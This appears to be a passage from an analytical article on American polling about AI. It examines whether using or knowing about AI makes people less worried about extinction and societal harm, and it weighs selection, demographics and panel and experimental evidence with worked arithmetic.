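A smaller study found no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people recruited online about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content to autonomous weapons. Travis M.'s *Study Report* averaged each person's answers into one concern score and compared it with how much they said they knew. The rank correlation was −0.06 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship), which is well within what chance would produce.

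This is compatible with YouGov's result from late 2024, although the two seem to conflict. Of the 16 worries in the concern score, only the one about superintelligence (AI that drastically surpasses human abilities in every domain) is closely related to extinction. For individual worries, the study listed only correlations stronger than 0.15, and the only one for superintelligence was with spirituality. YouGov's 15-point gap is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.10, so the study would not have listed a link of that size.

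The sample also included only ten self-described experts and one person who claimed no knowledge, so the study could easily have missed a rise in concern confined to the people who claim to know most.

Travis M. also describes an experiment on the effect of information. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer text on superintelligence warned that it could mean the end of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 problems, on a scale from 0 to 4, was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading a few paragraphs about risks apparently doesn't raise concern much, at least among people who mostly claimed moderate knowledge already.

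The kind of knowledge may matter more than the amount. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and compared their beliefs with their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Among experts who knew that concept, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The survey didn't cover the general public, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. But the finding suggests that someone can know a lot about AI without having encountered the arguments for taking extinction seriously.

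### Does belief in AI's power explain the worry?

A simple explanation for these results is that frequent users and well-informed people think AI is more powerful, and therefore find it more frightening. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* supports the link between perceived power and worry. In its March 2024 poll of 1,114 people, 59% said AI was a uniquely powerful technology that would dramatically change society, 19% said it was like many earlier technologies and would bring modest changes, and 22% were unsure. Of those who saw AI as uniquely powerful, 91% preferred a slow, controlled approach to developing it, compared with 78% of those who expected modest changes.

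That 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, because heavy weighting made the poll less precise. The question also linked the slow approach to "keeping society safe" and set it against everyone's freedom to benefit from AI as soon as possible. The institute, which campaigns for a slowdown, concluded that voters will grow more concerned as AI grows more powerful. But nearly four in five people who expected only modest changes also wanted to go slowly, so belief in AI's power can't be the main reason for caution.

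The first half of the explanation also has support. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 70% of weekly AI users and 56% of everyone else thought AI would surpass humans or already had.

This 14-point difference in belief is too small to explain the whole 26-point gap in fear of extinction that YouGov found in 2023 between frequent users and people who never used AI. Even if everyone who held this belief feared extinction and nobody else did, the difference would account for only 14 points, about half the gap. The actual link between belief and fear is much weaker, so the effect would be smaller still, unless the difference in belief was much wider in 2023.

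In February and March 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens about technology in general. Those who had ever worked in the technology industry were more likely than respondents overall to think some technology was likely to become more intelligent than people (54% against 46%). But they were about as likely to be concerned that a technology would end the human race (43% against 41%), and slightly more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%).

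Politics also complicates the explanation. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same rapid advances in AI. Liberals may have become more convinced of AI's power, but distrust of the companies and politicians in charge of it could explain the change just as well.

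### Expecting benefits and fearing catastrophe

A person can be optimistic about AI and still fear extinction, because a good outcome can be likely while extinction remains possible. Imagine a daily user who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will make society much better, a 15% chance that it will change little and a 5% chance that it will end humanity. She can truthfully tell a pollster that AI's effect will probably be positive and that she is very concerned about extinction. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped and will do little except fill the internet with rubbish expects a negative effect but has no reason to fear extinction. If users resemble the first person and non-users resemble the second, users will appear less worried about AI's overall effect but more worried about extinction.

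Many well-informed people see good reasons both to build superhuman AI and not to build it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 71% of high scorers called abundance a good reason to build it, and 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to. These shares add up to 150%, so at least half of high scorers must have given both answers. Among low scorers, the shares were 54% and 48%, so as few as 2% may have given both.

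Frequent users' views on less extreme outcomes are similarly mixed. In early 2026, 72% of heavy users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a positive impact on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. That summer, the two groups were about equally likely to expect a negative impact on jobs (57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users), though heavy users were less pessimistic about some other things, such as education.

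Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that most people in a May 2026 survey described their own AI use in generally positive terms. Yet 69% of adults thought AI would weaken bonds between people, and 65% had used a large language model in the past week. Even if everyone who had not used one that week thought so, about half of those who had must have thought so too.

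## Does using AI make people less worried?

AI users may worry less than non-users for three reasons. Using AI may reassure people, perhaps because they find it helpful or learn its limits. Worried people may avoid AI, so users were less worried before they started (selection). Or a third factor, such as age, sex, education or type of job, may make people both more likely to use AI and less likely to fear it. All three can be true at once, and a poll that interviews people only once can't separate them.

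Gallup suggested in 2025 that acceptance of AI may follow as its use expands. Use has expanded since then, so this suggestion can now be tested.

### More use, but not less worry

The share of Americans who use AI tools every week nearly doubled between YouGov's surveys of June 2023 and spring 2026. Worry about extinction fell for a while and then came back.

| YouGov poll | Weekly users | Concerned about extinction | Negative about AI's effect on society |
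|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | – | 46% | – |
| June 2023 | 20% | – | 35% |
| November 2023 | – | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | – | 39% | 42% |
| December 2024 | – | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 28% | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 32% | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 37% | 45% | 46% |

The polls are not perfectly comparable. YouGov (2023) put the extinction question to adults in April and November 2023, but its figures from March 2024 onwards are for adult citizens. This probably matters little, because fewer than one in ten American adults are not citizens. Even if their answers differed from citizens' by 20 points, including them would move the total by less than two. The society question also changed, from the effects of several technologies, including AI, in June 2023 to what AI's effects "will be" in later versions.

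Worry about extinction rose back from 36% to 45%, a larger change than chance would usually produce with samples of about 1,100. But neither this rise nor the earlier fall looks like an effect of use, which grew throughout. It also wasn't obvious that use would reduce this worry, because frequent users were the more worried group in April 2023.

Workers' fear for their own jobs has barely changed. In July 2023, 35% of workers were concerned that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and YouGov (2025) found the same figure two years later. In spring 2026, when the question also included pay cuts, it was 36%. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who used AI at work every week rose from 24% to 33%.

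Gallup's later polling doesn't support its suggestion either. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. In Switzerland, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys of about 1,500 adults each from early 2022 and the summer of 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out, and found that acceptance of AI had fallen.

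So Americans as a whole have not become more accepting of AI as its use has grown. Using AI could still make each new user a little less worried, if the news raises everyone's worry by more.

### A worked example from 2025

The spring of 2025 shows how small the effect of spreading use would be. In March, 28% of YouGov's respondents were weekly users. Of these, 17% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. By June, YouGov found that 32% were weekly users. If each group's views had stayed fixed, the national share expecting a negative effect would have dipped slightly:

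March: 0.28 × 17% + 0.72 × 50% ≈ 41%

June, with fixed views: 0.32 × 17% + 0.68 × 50% ≈ 39%

(YouGov's published figure for March was 40%. The difference is rounding.)

Instead the share rose to 47%. Among weekly users it rose from 17% to 27%. YouGov didn't publish the figure for everyone else, but it follows from the other numbers: (47 − 0.32 × 27) / 0.68 ≈ 56%, up from 50%.

The fixed-views calculation is a strong form of the reassurance theory, because it assumes that new users take on the views of existing ones. But it predicts a fall of only one or two points, which is too small for a poll with a margin of ±4 to detect. The longer period, from June 2023 to April 2026, is a better test. Weekly use rose by 17 points, so with a 33-point gap between the groups, pessimism should have fallen by nearly 6 points. It rose by 11, though the change in the question may explain some of the increase.

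Weekly users may have become more negative partly because some new users were already sceptical. Suppose all the March users stayed and kept their views, and the 4% of the population who joined them were as negative as other non-users. The negative share of weekly users would then rise from 17% to 21%. To reach 27%, nearly every newcomer would have to be negative, which isn't believable. But people also stop using AI. If 8% of the population had started using it weekly and 4% had stopped, only 57% of the newcomers would have to be negative, which is quite possible.

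The arrival of newcomers can't explain the national rise from 40% to 47%. If people only moved from one group to the other and nobody changed their mind, the national total would stay the same. Some Americans must have become more pessimistic that spring, unless the rise was due to sampling error.

The subgroup figures are also rough. The March sample had about 320 weekly users and the June sample about 360, so the margin of error on the change is about ±8 points after weighting. The 10-point rise among weekly users only slightly exceeds that, and the 6-point rise among everyone else could be chance.

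### Young adults use AI most and have soured on it fastest

The youngest adults are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of people 65 and older, and that 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of the older group.

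Young adults' pessimism about AI is recent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 59% | 56% | 59% |

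In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 2025–2026 increase was the largest of any age group.

Young people have the most experience of chatbots and have become much more worried, which doesn't fit the simple theory that using AI reassures people. This isn't decisive, because young users may still be less worried than young non-users. People aged 50 to 64 fit the theory fairly well, because more of them have started using chatbots since 2024, and their concern has dropped by 9 points.

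In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 38% of under-30s trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of people 65 and older. Yet 44% of each group expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Trusting AI and expecting it to be good for the country seem to be fairly separate.

### Can age, sex or income explain the gap?

Demographic differences explain very little of the gap in worry between users and non-users. A trait contributes to the gap only if it is more common in one group and is also linked to how worried people are. Its contribution is roughly the product of those two differences. If a trait is 20 points more common among users, and the share who worry is 10 points lower among people who have it, it accounts for about 2 points of the gap.

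Age no longer helps explain why AI users worry less. Gottfried and colleagues' figures imply that if views depended only on age, chatbot users would be about 2 points more likely than non-users to expect a negative effect on society, because many users are young and young people are now more negative. In June 2023, age could have made users seem less worried, but only by about 2 points. In YouGov's survey that month, 27% of under-30s were negative about AI's effects, compared with 40% of people 65 and older.

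Sex and income could explain a small part of the gap in worry between users and non-users. Men are more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and less likely to expect a negative effect on society (36% against 43%). By the same arithmetic, this difference makes daily users look more optimistic by less than one point. People with high incomes use chatbots more and are less pessimistic than people with low incomes, which adds perhaps another point. Education may add one or two. These effects are much smaller than the gaps of about 33 and 26 points that YouGov and NORC found on general harm.

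A person's outlook on science and technology may better explain why AI users worry less. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) examined factors associated with concern about AI in a large survey of American adults. These included past use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, general trust in science, and whether people favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. Someone who likes new technology may both try ChatGPT early and expect little harm from it, but pollsters rarely ask about such attitudes.

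Jobs matter too, because they affect who uses AI. *AI in the Workplace* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees. Where employers made AI tools available, 67% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of staff who weren't managers. Use was also more common among people who strongly agreed that their manager supported it (78%, compared with 44% of others). Current AI tools suit desk work, so people who do it have more reason to use AI and to think well of it.

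### People who stay away on purpose

The same survey contains the most direct evidence of selection. Kemp compares non-users with infrequent users at organisations that provide AI tools, so lack of access can't explain why the non-users don't use them.

| Reason given (Gallup, February 2026) | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
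| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Users and non-users differ much more on ethical opposition to AI and doubts about its usefulness than on privacy. This fits Annenberg's finding that heavy users and non-users are equally pessimistic about privacy. Nearly everyone shares that worry, so it can't do much to explain who uses AI and who doesn't.

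About a quarter of non-users with access to AI said they had tried it at work and not found it helpful, according to *'I don't need help'*, an Associated Press article on the survey (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). If disappointed people stop using AI, the remaining users will look satisfied even if using it has improved nobody's opinion of it.

Outside work, people seem to avoid chatbots as much from lack of interest as from fear. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45% and not knowing how to use them for 29%. Most (67%) thought they were unlikely to start within a year. But Pew's list didn't include harm to society, so we can't tell how many people avoid chatbots because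 they fear what AI will do to the country. Respondents may also have given a respectable reason for a choice they had never thought much about.

Selection could account for the whole gap on general harm. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 65% of people who had never used AI expected it to make society worse, compared with about 38% of weekly users. Suppose that 43% of those who had never used it were ethically opposed to it, the same share as in Gallup's workplace data, and that all of them expected it to make society worse. Among the rest, only (65 − 43) / 57 ≈ 39% would expect the same, which is close to the figure for weekly users. Both assumptions probably overstate the effect of selection, so this calculation gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

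One comparison partly avoids the problem, because employers usually decide whether a workplace adopts AI. O'Brien and Sanders report that 23% of people at companies that had adopted AI thought new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all workers. About four in ten workers were at such companies, which implies around 15% for the rest. Working at a company that has adopted AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about losing their jobs, though companies may adopt it first where it can replace the most work.

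### Following the same people, or assigning use at random

No panel study or experiment has yet settled whether using AI makes Americans less worried about it. The closest is an Annenberg Public Policy Center panel, which interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again that summer, keeping 93% of its first sample. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so there was no clear change.

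That average could hide changes in both directions. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.66 for how often they used AI and 0.64 for the impact they expected it to have, so many people changed their answers to both questions. A better test of whether using AI reassures people would be whether those who started using it between the waves became more optimistic than those who didn't. Annenberg has the data for this comparison, but its report doesn't include it.

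Sorting may explain some of the change between the waves. Reported use fell, as the share using AI almost every day dropped from 22% to 16% and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. Over the same months, the negative share rose by 8 points among non-users and fell by 5 among heavy users, while the national figure barely moved. This would happen if sceptical people cut back on AI and joined the non-users without changing their views. But both shifts in the negative share are within the margin of error, and real changes of mind could produce the same numbers.

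Experiments can avoid selection because chance decides who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers recruited 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned people to stop for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. The design suits the question well, but the study was about well-being and social life, not opinions of AI. The participants were also committed users, and having them stop for two weeks may reveal little about how trying AI for the first time affects a wary person.

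A 28-day trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, varying the topic and whether they typed or spoke. Emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it, which suggests that assigned use can change how people feel about AI. But every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't compare use with non-use, and wanting a chatbot's support is different from thinking AI is safe for society.

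Short laboratory sessions with ChatGPT can also make people more accepting of AI, depending on how they use it. This is some evidence that using AI reassures people, at least when acceptance is measured soon afterwards. It doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months or extends to worries about jobs, deepfakes or extinction.
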